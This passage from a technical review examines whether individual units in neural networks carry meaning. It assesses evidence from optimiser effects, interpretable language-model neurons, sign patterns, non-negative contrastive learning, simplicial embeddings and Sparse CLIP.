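Adam's effect may be weaker in convolutional networks. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) compared ordinary training with training in rotated parameter spaces. Rotation made transformers train worse but barely affected a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The ResNet's similar accuracy does not prove that all axes are equivalent, but it gives no sign that training with Adam benefited from the original ones. SimCLR's developers used LARS instead of Adam. LARS scales the step for a whole layer at once.

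### Where a unit can sit

Whether these mechanisms apply to a unit depends on where it is in the network. A transformer layer contains an attention part and an MLP, a small network made of a linear map, an activation function and another linear map. Both parts add their results to the residual stream, a running sum that later layers take as input. Papers on language models usually use "neuron" only for a hidden unit of the MLP.

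| Place | Does an activation function act on each unit? | Can the optimiser favour the axes? |
|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden layer, after the activation function | Yes | Yes, with Adam |
| Residual stream | No | Yes, with Adam |
| Encoder output of a ResNet | Yes, ReLU followed by an average over image positions | Yes with Adam, no with LARS |
| Encoder output of a vision transformer | No, it is the normalised residual stream | Yes, with Adam |
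| Projector output | Usually no, because the last layer is linear | Yes with Adam, no with LARS |

The residual stream is the best place to look for an effect of the optimiser alone, because layers read from it and write to it through linear maps, which in theory should leave its axes arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, discuss evidence that the axes are not arbitrary, and tentatively attribute this to Adam's separate scaling of each dimension. They confidently ruled out two other explanations, layer normalisation and rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

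### The return to neurons in 2026

Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early.

The boldest claim is in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks. The paper treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". From preliminary audits of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, it estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with related minor ones. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

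Cammarata defines a job broadly. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as one concept that grew offshoots, not as a mixture. Another neuron activates strongly on the Titanic and weakly on topics including other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single thing.

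Counting poles also makes the result weaker than a claim about whole units. Even if every pole matched exactly one concept, a neuron could represent one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative. A correlation or AUROC for either concept would use all the neuron's values, including weak ones and those with the opposite sign.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with a better architecture but the same size and training data. Almost no last-layer neurons were easy to interpret in the original, but 99–100% were in the new version. This suggests that some famous examples of mixed neurons came from flaws in one architecture. The result is less informative about self-supervised training, because InceptionV1 learns from labelled images.

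*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion, studied MLP neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many sub-networks. The team counted a neuron's roles by what drives it and how later neurons use its output, not by whether the texts that activate it look alike. Most neurons had one role, or one that far outweighed the others, though some mixed several.

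A short description predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison was with random text. A label that is much too broad could also pass that test, just as "animal" fits every picture that activates a pet unit. Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which is also where the descriptions work best.

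When the same team removed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Each neuron may have a clear role, but every prediction depends on a great many of them. Outsiders have not yet tested the 90% estimate, but inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to check it.

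Research on circuits, the sets of components that together produce a behaviour, also supports this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE entries do. Sparse circuits make neurons convenient to study, although a small circuit can still contain neurons that are hard to name.

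### Judging a neuron by its output

Most earlier researchers studied which inputs activate a neuron. In their Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead examine what an MLP neuron adds to the residual stream. They explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its current activation.

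Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct illustrates the difference between interpreting a unit by its inputs and by its output. It is active in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects are unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases, making the word "John" more likely.

Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't measure how many neurons have only one function, since a neuron could add one concept in one context and another elsewhere. It also doesn't directly measure how well a unit scores against a given concept. The John neuron, for example, would score poorly against both "computer security" and "religion".

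The readings come from the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The lens averages Jacobians over many positions in text. Jacobians describe how small changes at one point in the network affect later values. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions are very noisy and corrupt the average, so the 1% figure depends partly on how well the lens works.

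The two-part study also doesn't imply that each fact or concept has its own neuron. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although those neurons tended to represent related concepts. They report that the neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Patterns of signs across many units

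A 2026 paper from Amazon looks at the residual stream instead of MLP neurons. Nalagatla, in *Bag of Dims*, proposes that a unit's sign carries content and its size carries confidence. For each category, such as animals, the method finds the units whose sign best separates members from everything else. If p₊ is the share of members with a positive value on a unit and p₋ is the share among the other examples, the unit's AUROC is

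½ + ½ |p₊ − p₋|.

The units that score above a threshold, usually 0.75, form the category's pattern. To classify a new example, the method counts how many of these units have the expected sign. Across 175 word categories in four language models, the best single unit had an average AUROC of 0.77 to 0.84, while the whole pattern reached 0.975 to 0.993.

To estimate what scores chance would produce, Nalagatla repeated the procedure with 100 random sets of words for each model. All 175 categories scored above the 95th percentile of these random sets in every model. Untrained models did much worse, with average scores of 0.60 to 0.68. The categories are therefore not arbitrary groupings, and training creates the structure that the method finds.

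Neither control compares the native axes with rotated ones, which matters because signs along random axes also preserve similarity. Two embeddings separated by an angle of θ radians have the same sign along a random direction with probability 1 − θ/π. Similar embeddings would therefore share most of their signs even after a random rotation, and a pattern of many signs could still identify a category.

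Nalagatla also argues for the native axes on the grounds that the weights of a trained linear probe had the sign expected from each unit's own score in 99.9% of cases. This would probably also hold after a rotation. When units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a standard linear classifier weights each unit by the difference between its average value inside the category and its average value outside it, whichever axes are used.

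The paper also tested the 768 units of the final layer's summary token in DINOv2-Base, a self-supervised vision transformer, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. At least one unit had an AUROC above 0.70 in nine of twelve broad categories, compared with eleven of twelve for a similar transformer trained with labels. The table also gives the number of units that would pass 0.70 by chance if every sign were a fair coin toss.

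| Category | Images | Best unit's AUROC | Units above 0.70 | Expected by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primate | 18 | 0.819 | 30 | 0.1 |
| Cat | 13 | 0.780 | 26 | 2.6 |
| Fish | 16 | 0.741 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Flower | 11 | 0.736 | 9 | 9.0 |
| Furniture | 12 | 0.749 | 2 | 4.9 |
| Dog | 118 | 0.666 | 0 | 0.0 |

The count of nine is a poor summary of these results. Flowers and furniture pass the threshold, but they have so few images that luck could explain it. Dogs fail, but their score of 0.666 is far beyond chance, because with 118 images the best of 768 units responding at random would reach only about 0.58. In a separate analysis at layer 11, all twelve categories scored above the null of random image sets. So some DINOv2 units track broad categories, but only moderately well.

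Even if the native axes are better than rotated ones, *Bag of Dims* does not support the idea that each concept has its own unit. In the language models, each pattern that the method found without labels used roughly 600 to 2,800 units, and the patterns shared many of them. When Nalagatla reversed a category's signs while a model was generating text, the model became less likely to produce words from that category. Reversing one unit had no effect, and the change appeared only when some 200 to 500 units were reversed. Meaningful axes of this kind would each have a fixed role but seldom represent a concept alone.

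### From language models to vision encoders

Most of the 2026 evidence concerns MLP neurons inside language models, while the embeddings that people use from vision encoders are outputs. The difference is more than one of subject matter. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and adds the vector vᵢ, an MLP layer contributes

Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢⱼ

to unit j of the residual stream. A neuron with one clear job therefore appears in the stream as a direction, vᵢ, and each unit of the stream sums contributions from many neurons. In Qwen 3.5-4B, a single MLP layer has 9,216 neurons but writes to only 2,560 units, so most neurons cannot have a unit to themselves.

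The objection is strong for vision transformers because their output is the residual stream. Nalagatla checked the link directly in DINOv2 by taking the MLP neurons that responded most selectively to a category and comparing what they wrote to the residual stream with the category's sign pattern. The signs matched 50% of the time, the same as for randomly chosen neurons. Clean neurons inside such a model would be weak evidence for clean units in its output.

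The objection is weaker for convolutional encoders such as SimCLR's ResNet-50. Their output units come straight from ReLU, and averaging each unit over image positions doesn't mix it with the others, so in this respect they are much like MLP neurons. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 shows that late units in a convolutional network can be easy to interpret, but that network was trained with labels. Bird's autoencoders learned without labels, but they were tiny and their named units were hand-picked. The argument for meaningful units in self-supervised encoders is therefore strongest for outputs that follow a ReLU. A mechanism exists there that could make single units meaningful, but these studies don't directly measure whether they are.

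## The view that constraints decide: non-negative embeddings

Rotating the projector output doesn't change SimCLR's loss, and the projector's linear last layer can produce the rotated values just as easily. In Non-negative Contrastive Learning (NCL), Wang and colleagues add a ReLU after that layer and leave the rest of the training unchanged. They prove that, under certain assumptions, each unit then tracks one hidden class of images. On this view, whether single units mean anything depends on the constraints the designer puts on the embedding.

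### Contrastive learning as matrix factorisation

The proof uses a simpler loss than SimCLR's, which HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, introduced. For a view x, a second view x⁺ of the same image and an unrelated view x⁻, the spectral contrastive loss is

L(f) = −2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²],

where E is an average over views. The first part rewards similarity between partners. The second penalises any inner product between unrelated views, whether positive or negative, so it pushes their embeddings towards being perpendicular.

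HaoChen and colleagues show that minimising this loss amounts to factorising a matrix. Let P(x) be the probability that random cropping and colour distortion produce the view x, and P(x,x′) the probability that they produce x and x′ as a pair. The co-occurrence matrix Ā has the entries

Ā(x,x′) = P(x,x′) / √(P(x)P(x′)).

A crop of a cat and a crop of a dog have an entry of practically zero, since hardly any photograph could yield both. Now let F be a matrix with one row, √P(x) f(x), for each view. The factorisation error is

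‖Ā − FFᵀ‖² = Σ [Ā(x,x′) − √(P(x)P(x′)) f(x)·f(x′)]².

Expanding the square gives a constant plus two sums, −2 Σ P(x,x′) f(x)·f(x′) and Σ P(x)P(x′)(f(x)·f(x′))², which are the two parts of the loss. Training therefore fits the inner products of the embeddings to how often views occur together.

Suppose there are four equally common views, two of cats and two of cars, and any two views in the same group are equally likely to form a pair. The entries of Ā are then 0.5 within a group and 0 between groups. The embeddings (1.41, 0) for cats and (0, 1.41) for cars reproduce these entries exactly. So do (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which are the same embeddings after a 45-degree rotation. In the rotated version, unit 2 is 1 on every view, so it carries no information.

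### What a ban on negative values changes

NCL replaces f(x) with f₊(x) = ReLU(f(x)). The same algebra then turns the spectral loss into non-negative matrix factorisation, in which F cannot have negative entries. Wang and colleagues took the idea from Lee and Seung, who factorised photographs of faces this way in 1999. Each component covered one region of the face, while the components from principal component analysis, which allows negative values, had no clear meaning.

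The cat and car embeddings, divided by 1.41, are the rows of the 2×2 identity matrix. Rotating these rows by an angle θ gives (cos θ, sin θ) and (−sin θ, cos θ). Both rows are non-negative only if sin θ is zero and cos θ is positive, so θ must be 0. Swapping the two units also keeps the entries non-negative, but it only renumbers the units.

The argument holds only if some images lie exactly on an axis. If the only embeddings were (0.9, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9), one could rotate them by up to 24 degrees in either direction before a negative value appeared. Non-negativity would then rule out most rotations but would not fix the axes exactly.

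Banning negative values also produces zeros. The rotated cat and car embeddings have an inner product of zero because two terms cancel, −1 + 1. Non-negative terms can't cancel, so two non-negative embeddings are perpendicular only if every unit is zero in at least one of them. Pushing the embeddings of unrelated images apart therefore means setting units to zero.

*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022), a theory of brain cells, reaches a similar conclusion. Its simulated networks developed neurons that were each selective for a single factor when the neurons' activity was non-negative and training also kept the energy in activity or weights low.

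### The ideal embedding

Wang and colleagues assume that images belong to m latent classes, groups that exist in the data but that nobody has labelled. They also assume that the two views in a pair are independent draws from one latent class:

P(x,x′) = Σ_c P(c) P(x|c) P(x′|c).

With m units, one optimal embedding then has the coordinates

φ_c(x) = P(c|x) / √P(c).

Each unit's value is the probability that the image belongs to one latent class, multiplied by a factor that is larger for rarer classes. With four equally common classes, an image that certainly belongs to the second has the embedding (0, 2, 0, 0), and one that is equally likely to belong to the first or second has (1, 1, 0, 0). By Bayes' rule, the inner products of these embeddings equal the entries of Ā, so the factorisation error is zero.

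The proof that φ is the only optimal embedding, up to the order of its units, needs one more assumption, that every latent class has at least one unambiguous example, an image with P(c|x) = 1. Any other optimal embedding must be φ multiplied by some orthogonal matrix T. On the unambiguous example of class c, φ has a single non-zero entry, so the new embedding of that image is a positive multiple of row c of T. Because embeddings must be non-negative, that row can't contain negative entries. The same holds for every class, and an orthogonal matrix without negative entries can only reorder the units.

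The theorem assumes as many units as classes. If there are more units, a class can be split between two of them, each equal to φ_c/√2, without changing any inner product. Each unit still corresponds to only one class, but it may share that class with other units.

Even this ideal embedding does not give every human concept its own unit. Wang and colleagues expect latent classes to be finer than ordinary labels, with "dog" covering many breeds. To read out "dog", their optimal classifier weights each breed's unit by √P(c) and adds them up:

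Σ √P(c) φ_c(x) = Σ P(c|x) = P(dog|x).

Each breed has a unit in this scheme, and "dog" is a direction.

Fixing the axes also doesn't make them meaningful. *Identifiable Contrastive Learning with Automatic Feature Importance Discovery* (2023) proves that tri-factor contrastive learning, which changes the loss in a different way, can determine every unit exactly. Principal component analysis usually fixes its axes too, but those axes can have little meaning, as in Lee and Seung's face example. In NCL, the meaning comes from the assumption about latent classes.

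### Do real images satisfy the assumptions?

The first assumption is harder to defend. Two crops of one dog photograph show the same dog, background and lighting, so they resemble each other far more than two random dog pictures do. For this reason, HaoChen and colleagues designed their theory to avoid assuming that views are independent within a labelled class. They note that the views are independent given the original photograph, but consider the photograph too complex to serve as a hidden variable.

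Wang and colleagues reply that the assumption becomes plausible once the latent classes are fine enough, such as a specific type of car. If every photograph is its own class, it holds automatically. But their theorem requires at least as many units as latent classes. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, one class per training image would mean 50,000 classes, and their projector has 256 outputs. Finer classes therefore make the assumption safer but a shortage of units more likely. Nobody knows whether any level of detail satisfies both conditions.

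One NCL experiment drew each pair from the same labelled CIFAR-10 category instead of from one photograph, which makes the ten categories the latent classes. NCL then concentrated its activity in about ten units, as the theory predicts, while ordinary contrastive learning spread it widely. The prediction held when the assumption was true, but the experiment used human labels to make it true, so it can't show that unlabelled crops would lead to the same classes.

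Wang and colleagues checked the second assumption by counting active units per image on CIFAR-10. About 70% of images had fewer than 20 active units, and the 16 sparsest had two each, whereas an unambiguous image should have one. They consider this close enough because training is noisy. But the count only describes the trained embedding, and an image can have few active units without belonging to a single latent class.

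### Consistency, zeros and SEPIN

In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained a small encoder, ResNet-18, with and without the ReLU and compared the projector outputs. They used SimCLR's usual loss, which the uniqueness theorem does not cover, but a run with the spectral loss gave similar results. About 90% of NCL's units were zero on a typical image.

Class consistency, the share of a unit's activating images that come from their most common class, was also much higher for NCL. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 and found an average of 53.8% for NCL and 10.0% for SimCLR. SimCLR's units are almost never zero, so nearly every image counts as activating them, and with ten equal classes their consistency is bound to be about 10%. The gap of 44 points therefore doesn't measure how much more meaningful NCL's units are.

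Comparing the images that activate each unit most strongly is fairer, because it doesn't depend on activations being zero. Wang and colleagues show these images for the units with the highest average activation. The images for a SimCLR unit mix categories such as deer and aeroplanes, while those for an NCL unit mostly come from one category. This is good evidence about the most active units, though it relies on judging the images by eye.

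Consistency can also make a sparse embedding look better than it is. A unit that is active on a single test image scores 100%, and Wang and colleagues report that many NCL units are active on only a few examples. The average also excludes units that never activate, which made up 86 of the 512 units in one NCL model. Letting some gradient through to inactive units during training helped on the CIFAR datasets but did worse than plain ReLU on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

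Their other main measure, SEPIN, needs no labels. It estimates how much information about the input x a unit provides beyond all the other units:

I(x; fᵢ | all other units) = I(x; f) − I(x; f without unit i).

Here I is mutual information, estimated from the contrastive loss with and without the unit. SEPIN@k is the average score of the k highest-scoring units. The table gives the results on ImageNet-100, multiplied by 100.

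| | SEPIN@1 | SEPIN@10 | SEPIN@100 | All units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| NCL | 7.43 | 5.93 | 3.87 | 0.48 |

SEPIN measures the information a unit carries that no other unit does. NCL's best unit scores over eight times as high as SimCLR's best, but the averages over all units are practically equal. The top 100 of 2,048 units hold about 39% of the total in NCL and 7% in SimCLR, so the non-negativity constraint concentrates this information in fewer units without adding to it. A unit with a high SEPIN isn't necessarily monosemantic, because a unit that mixes two concepts found nowhere else in the embedding would also score well.

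The results were less encouraging when Wang and colleagues trained NCL and SimCLR on dSprites, a dataset of simple drawings that vary in known factors (shape, size, orientation and position). They measured the mutual information gap, which is 1 when each factor appears in just one unit and 0 when at least two units share it equally. NCL scored 0.065 and SimCLR 0.037, both very close to zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that SimCLR's augmentations may not suit this dataset. Random crops change position and apparent size, so the loss is lower when the network ignores those factors.

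### Keeping 512 of 2,048 units

If information is concentrated in a few units, we should be able to delete the rest. Wang and colleagues scaled each embedding to length 1 and ranked the 2,048 projector outputs by average activation. They then kept the top quarter and trained linear probes on ImageNet-100.

| Units kept | SimCLR accuracy | NCL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 | 66.8% | 68.9% |
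| 512 at random | 66.2% | 64.3% |
| 512 with the highest average activation | 66.5% | 68.9% |

NCL lost nothing, but SimCLR lost only 0.3 points, so NCL did only slightly better. The random choice is more informative. NCL lost 4.6 points and SimCLR 0.6, so the choice of units matters a great deal for NCL and hardly at all for SimCLR. This could be because NCL's axes are special and SimCLR's are close to arbitrary. It could also be because many of NCL's units are nearly always zero, since deleting them would change little. In image retrieval, NCL's score also held steady, at 14.2, while SimCLR's fell from 10.9 to 10.2.

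These results all concern the projector output, where the ReLU is applied. For their main accuracy results, Wang and colleagues discarded the projector, as is usual, and probed the encoder output. NCL reached 69.4% on ImageNet-100, compared with 68.7% for SimCLR, and 59.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 58.6%.

The evidence for clearer units and the evidence for good accuracy thus come from different layers. Using an NCL encoder without its projector gives the accuracy, but none of these experiments shows that the encoder's units are clearer than SimCLR's. The theorem does not show this either, because the loss does not depend directly on inner products of encoder outputs. A ResNet encoder's output is also non-negative in SimCLR, so non-negativity does not distinguish the two encoders.

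Keeping the projector lowers probe accuracy. Kuang and colleagues trained NCL on ImageNet-100 as a baseline for their own method. A probe reached 82.6% on the encoder output and 76.9% on the projector output, where fewer than 1% of values were non-zero. SimCLR did slightly better on both, with 83.4% and 77.9%. *Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that shares several authors with the original NCL study, also found no gain over SimCLR with clean labels. NCL scored 52.8% on CIFAR-100 against 54.5% for SimCLR, and 66.7% against 66.8% on ImageNet-100.

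NCL clearly outperformed SimCLR when the probe was trained on noisy labels, reaching 48.1% accuracy against 34.4% with 90% of the ImageNet-100 labels replaced at random. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to monosemantic units. In the SimCLR probe trained on those labels, correctly classified images did tend to have a more class-consistent top unit than misclassified ones. With clean labels, *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* again found NCL slightly more accurate than SimCLR, at 69.6% against 68.3% on ImageNet-100 and 60.7% against 59.7% on CIFAR-100. Together, the studies suggest that with clean labels, NCL doesn't reduce accuracy much or reliably improve it.

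### Concepts that many classes share

On harder datasets, NCL's units are far from pure, with an average consistency in the replication of 14.9% on ImageNet-100 and 9.9% on CIFAR-100. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* attributes this to a conflict in the loss. Two crops of a bird against a blue sky form a pair, so training raises a "sky" unit on both. A plane against the same sky is an unrelated image, so training also lowers the unit to push bird and plane apart. The gradient on such a unit averages near zero but varies widely from batch to batch, so the unit never stabilizes.

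The remedy, BayesNCL, adds a small gating network that outputs a number αₖ between 0 and 1 for each unit on each image. If αₖ is at most 0.5, BayesNCL sets the unit to zero before computing the loss. A second term in the loss keeps the αₖ values close to a preset rate ρ. The table compares average class consistency for the three methods.

| Dataset | SimCLR | NCL | BayesNCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 53.8% | 56.5% |
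| CIFAR-100 | 1.0% | 9.9% | 22.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | 1.0% | 14.9% | 36.1% |

The 142% relative gain on ImageNet-100 is the largest the paper reports, but the gain depends on the number of units. With 1,024 units, NCL scored 12.1% and BayesNCL 22.3%. With 4,096, they scored 17.6% and 24.9%. The gate helped at every width, but the 142% gain comes from the most favourable one. With a larger encoder, ResNet-50, both methods scored much lower, at 6.4% and 13.4%.

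The evidence for this conflict is fairly good. At ten checkpoints during training on CIFAR-100, the correlation between how often an NCL unit was active and how much its gradient varied was between 0.64 and 0.82. With the gate, it was lower at every checkpoint. Larger batches, which average out noise in the gradient, raised NCL's consistency from 9.9% with 256 images per batch to 20.0% with 4,096, close to BayesNCL's 22.3%, but the large-batch model's probe accuracy fell to 55.0%.

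The theory of why the gate closes is weaker. If a unit is active on a share π of images, the paper derives that its gate should close when

γπ(1 − π) < λ log(1/ρ),

where γ and λ are constants. For a background that appears almost everywhere, π is near 1 and the left side is near zero. But it is just as small when π is near zero, so the same rule would silence rare concepts, which the method is supposed to favour. The right side is the penalty for a gate that is always open, and the inequality leaves out the penalty for one that is always closed, λ log(1/(1 − ρ)). On the CIFAR datasets ρ was 0.8, which makes the closed gate about seven times as costly as the open one. The measured gains stand, but this derivation doesn't explain them.

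### Latent classes and the concepts people name

*Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* shows the top images for three NCL units with low class purity. Unit 1694 responds to grass and green terrain, unit 261 to human faces and bodies, and unit 1631 to blue backgrounds such as water, sky and snow. The paper treats these units as failures because their images come from many classes. Yet anyone can name the concepts they match ("grass", "person" and "blue background"), and by that standard they are among the best units in the model.

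Class consistency gives such units low scores even when they track their concepts well. With 100 equally common classes, a unit active on 10% of images scores at most 10%. CIFAR-10 contains six kinds of animal, so a perfect "animal" unit would have an AUROC of 1 for "animal" but a consistency of only 17%. Part of BayesNCL's higher score may therefore come from suppressing units that match broad human concepts. The units that its gate closes most often respond to foliage, to water and riverbanks, and to grids such as wire fences, window blinds and keyboards.

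The information remains in the embedding after these units are closed. A linear probe for the background of bird photographs was 93.4% accurate with BayesNCL and 93.3% with NCL. The background can still be decoded from a combination of units, even if training has discouraged the use of a single unit for it.

The opposite error is possible too. Suppose every boat in a dataset is on water and nothing else is. A unit that detects water would be perfectly consistent for "boat", and only pictures of boats on land could reveal the mistake. The theory doesn't rule this out, because a latent class is any group of images whose crops tend to occur together. Crops of one photograph usually share a background as well as an object, and the loss doesn't favour the one a person would mention first.

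There is still little evidence that goes beyond class labels. *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (2025) added NCL and SAEs to CLIP and judged each unit by both the images and the texts that activated it. These two had the highest monosemanticity scores of the methods compared. This supports the claim that non-negative units group similar things together, but it doesn't show whether each group matches a concept that people have a word for.

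## The view that constraints decide: simplices and sparsity

Banning negative values ties an embedding to its axes. Designers can constrain it further by making units compete in small groups or by setting how often each unit is active during training. They can also build a sparse code on top of an existing model without retraining it. All these methods produce embeddings in which few units matter for any one image, but only some of the studies check what those units stand for.

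### Units that compete in groups

Lavoie, Tsirigotis and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicial Embeddings in Self-Supervised Learning and Downstream Classification*, add a layer between the encoder and the projector. A linear map turns the encoder output into L groups of V numbers. Within each group i, a softmax then replaces every number zᵢⱼ with

exp(zᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢₖ/τ).

The new values in a group are positive and add up to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. Such values lie on a simplex, which for three units is a triangle with the corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The temperature τ controls how much of the total goes to the largest value. The table shows what happens to a group with the values 2, 1 and 0.

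| Temperature τ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The temperature also affects how firmly the axes are fixed. Since the projector's first layer can absorb a rotation, only the simplex constraint can rule rotations out. If some images push each unit close to 1, there are points near every corner of the triangle, and a rotation must carry corners to corners, so it can only reorder the units. But if every image gave values as even as those at τ = 10, all the points would be near the centre of the triangle, and rotating them about the centre by any angle would keep them inside the triangle. The underlying linear map might not be able to produce the rotated values exactly, but they would still satisfy the simplex constraint.

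Lavoie and colleagues checked how concentrated the values in each group of units were after training on CIFAR-100. At a temperature of τ = 0.01, most groups had nearly all of their total in one unit, while at high temperatures the values were close to uniform. However, at both 0.01 and 0.1, many groups had their total split about equally between two units. The paper's main CIFAR-100 model, built on BYOL, used τ = 1.

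The standard layer has 5,000 groups of 13 units, or 65,000 units. It raised probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 for all seven self-supervised methods tested, by between 1.7 points (MoCo) and 3.7 points (SimCLR, from 65.8% to 69.5%). On ImageNet, BYOL rose from 71.9% to 74.1%. The extra width does not explain these gains, since with a ResNet-50 encoder, a layer of the same width reached 69.8% on CIFAR-100 without the softmax and 77.3% with it. The probes used the constrained layer itself, so the accuracy and any clarity of the units belong to the same embedding, which was not the case for most of the NCL results.

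The gain requires many more parameters. With a ResNet-18, the network grew from 16.5 million to 313.7 million parameters, although a variant with 51.9 million kept most of the improvement. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) applies the same layer to reinforcement learning, where the aim is faster learning rather than nameable units.

### Do related classes share units?

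To see whether the units line up with meaning, Lavoie and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 superclasses of five, such as flowers and aquatic mammals. For each class they kept the K units with the largest weights, and they dropped any unit that only one class used. Two classes count as neighbours if they share a remaining unit. The coherence score is the average, over all classes, of

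neighbours in the same superclass / all neighbours.

A class has four relatives among the 99 others, so random neighbours would score about 4%.

With K = 5, the simplicial units linked classes into small, sensible clusters, including one of flowers and one of aquatic mammals, while ordinary BYOL linked them into one large tangle. Lavoie and colleagues report that the simplicial units were also more coherent than units from the wide layer without softmax or from BYOL after ICA. They plot the scores without printing values, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

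The wide layer is an essential comparison because a wide embedding looks tidier than a narrow one even if its units mean nothing. Suppose five units are picked at random for each of a hundred classes. Among the 512 outputs of a ResNet-18, these 500 choices would produce about 240 accidental links between classes, but among 65,000 units they would produce about two. The wide layer without softmax still gave a tangle of links, so width can't be the whole explanation.

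The score is only indirect evidence about single units because it is based on a probe's weights, which depend on how each unit combines with the other 64,999. A unit with a large weight may track the class poorly on its own. Dropping the units that serve only one class also removes the best candidates for a one-to-one match. The experiment makes it likely that related classes share units, but testing whether any single unit matches the concept "flower" would require a correlation or an AUROC for each unit.

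### Sparse CLIP

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) added a ReLU, as in NCL, to the last layer of each encoder and widened that layer's output 72-fold, from 768 to 55,296 units. They trained the model on 2.2 billion captioned images and compared it with a standard CLIP of the same size.

Smaller trial runs suggest the two changes depend on each other. The ReLU alone lowered accuracy, while widening alone did not raise it and left every unit active. Qin and colleagues also tried forcing sparsity more directly, by penalising activity or by keeping only the 512 largest values. Both methods did worse than the ReLU, probably because they made most units inactive from the start of training, whereas with the ReLU, zeros built up gradually.

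A cap on the factor that multiplies similarities in the loss controlled the final sparsity. A cap of 50 left 0.66% of units (roughly 365) active on an average input, and a cap of 40 left 0.47% (roughly 260). The table compares the accuracy of these two models with that of standard CLIP. Retrieval counts as correct only if the first result is right.

| Test | Standard CLIP | Sparse, 0.66% active | Sparse, 0.47% active |
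|---|---|---|---|
| General classification, average of six | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet alone | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Fine-grained classification, average of six | 80.4% | 81.0% | 79.9% |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

Qin and colleagues conclude that a model can be made interpretable without losing accuracy. This holds for classification, but the sparser model loses 3.7 and 5.7 points on the two retrieval tests. They suspect that it mostly encodes the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several things. The wider layer also adds 14% to the parameters of the image encoder, and they leave open whether the extra parameters explain the gains elsewhere. For comparison, they classified images from embeddings reconstructed by a published SAE for a smaller CLIP model. Accuracy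 fell by 0.9 points on the general tests and 1.6 on the fine-grained ones.

Their measure of interpretability, Clarity, is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of images that activate a unit, computed with the original CLIP image encoder. A model's score is the mean Clarity of all units activated by at least two images. The table gives the results for ImageNet and a sample of web images.

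| | ImageNet | Web images |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset baseline | 0.485 | 0.422 |
| Prisma SAE | 0.519 | 0.509 |
| Daujotas SAE | 0.521 | 0.450 |
| Sparse CLIP, 0.66% active | 0.549 | 0.542 |
| Sparse CLIP, 0.47% active | 0.559 | 0.557 |

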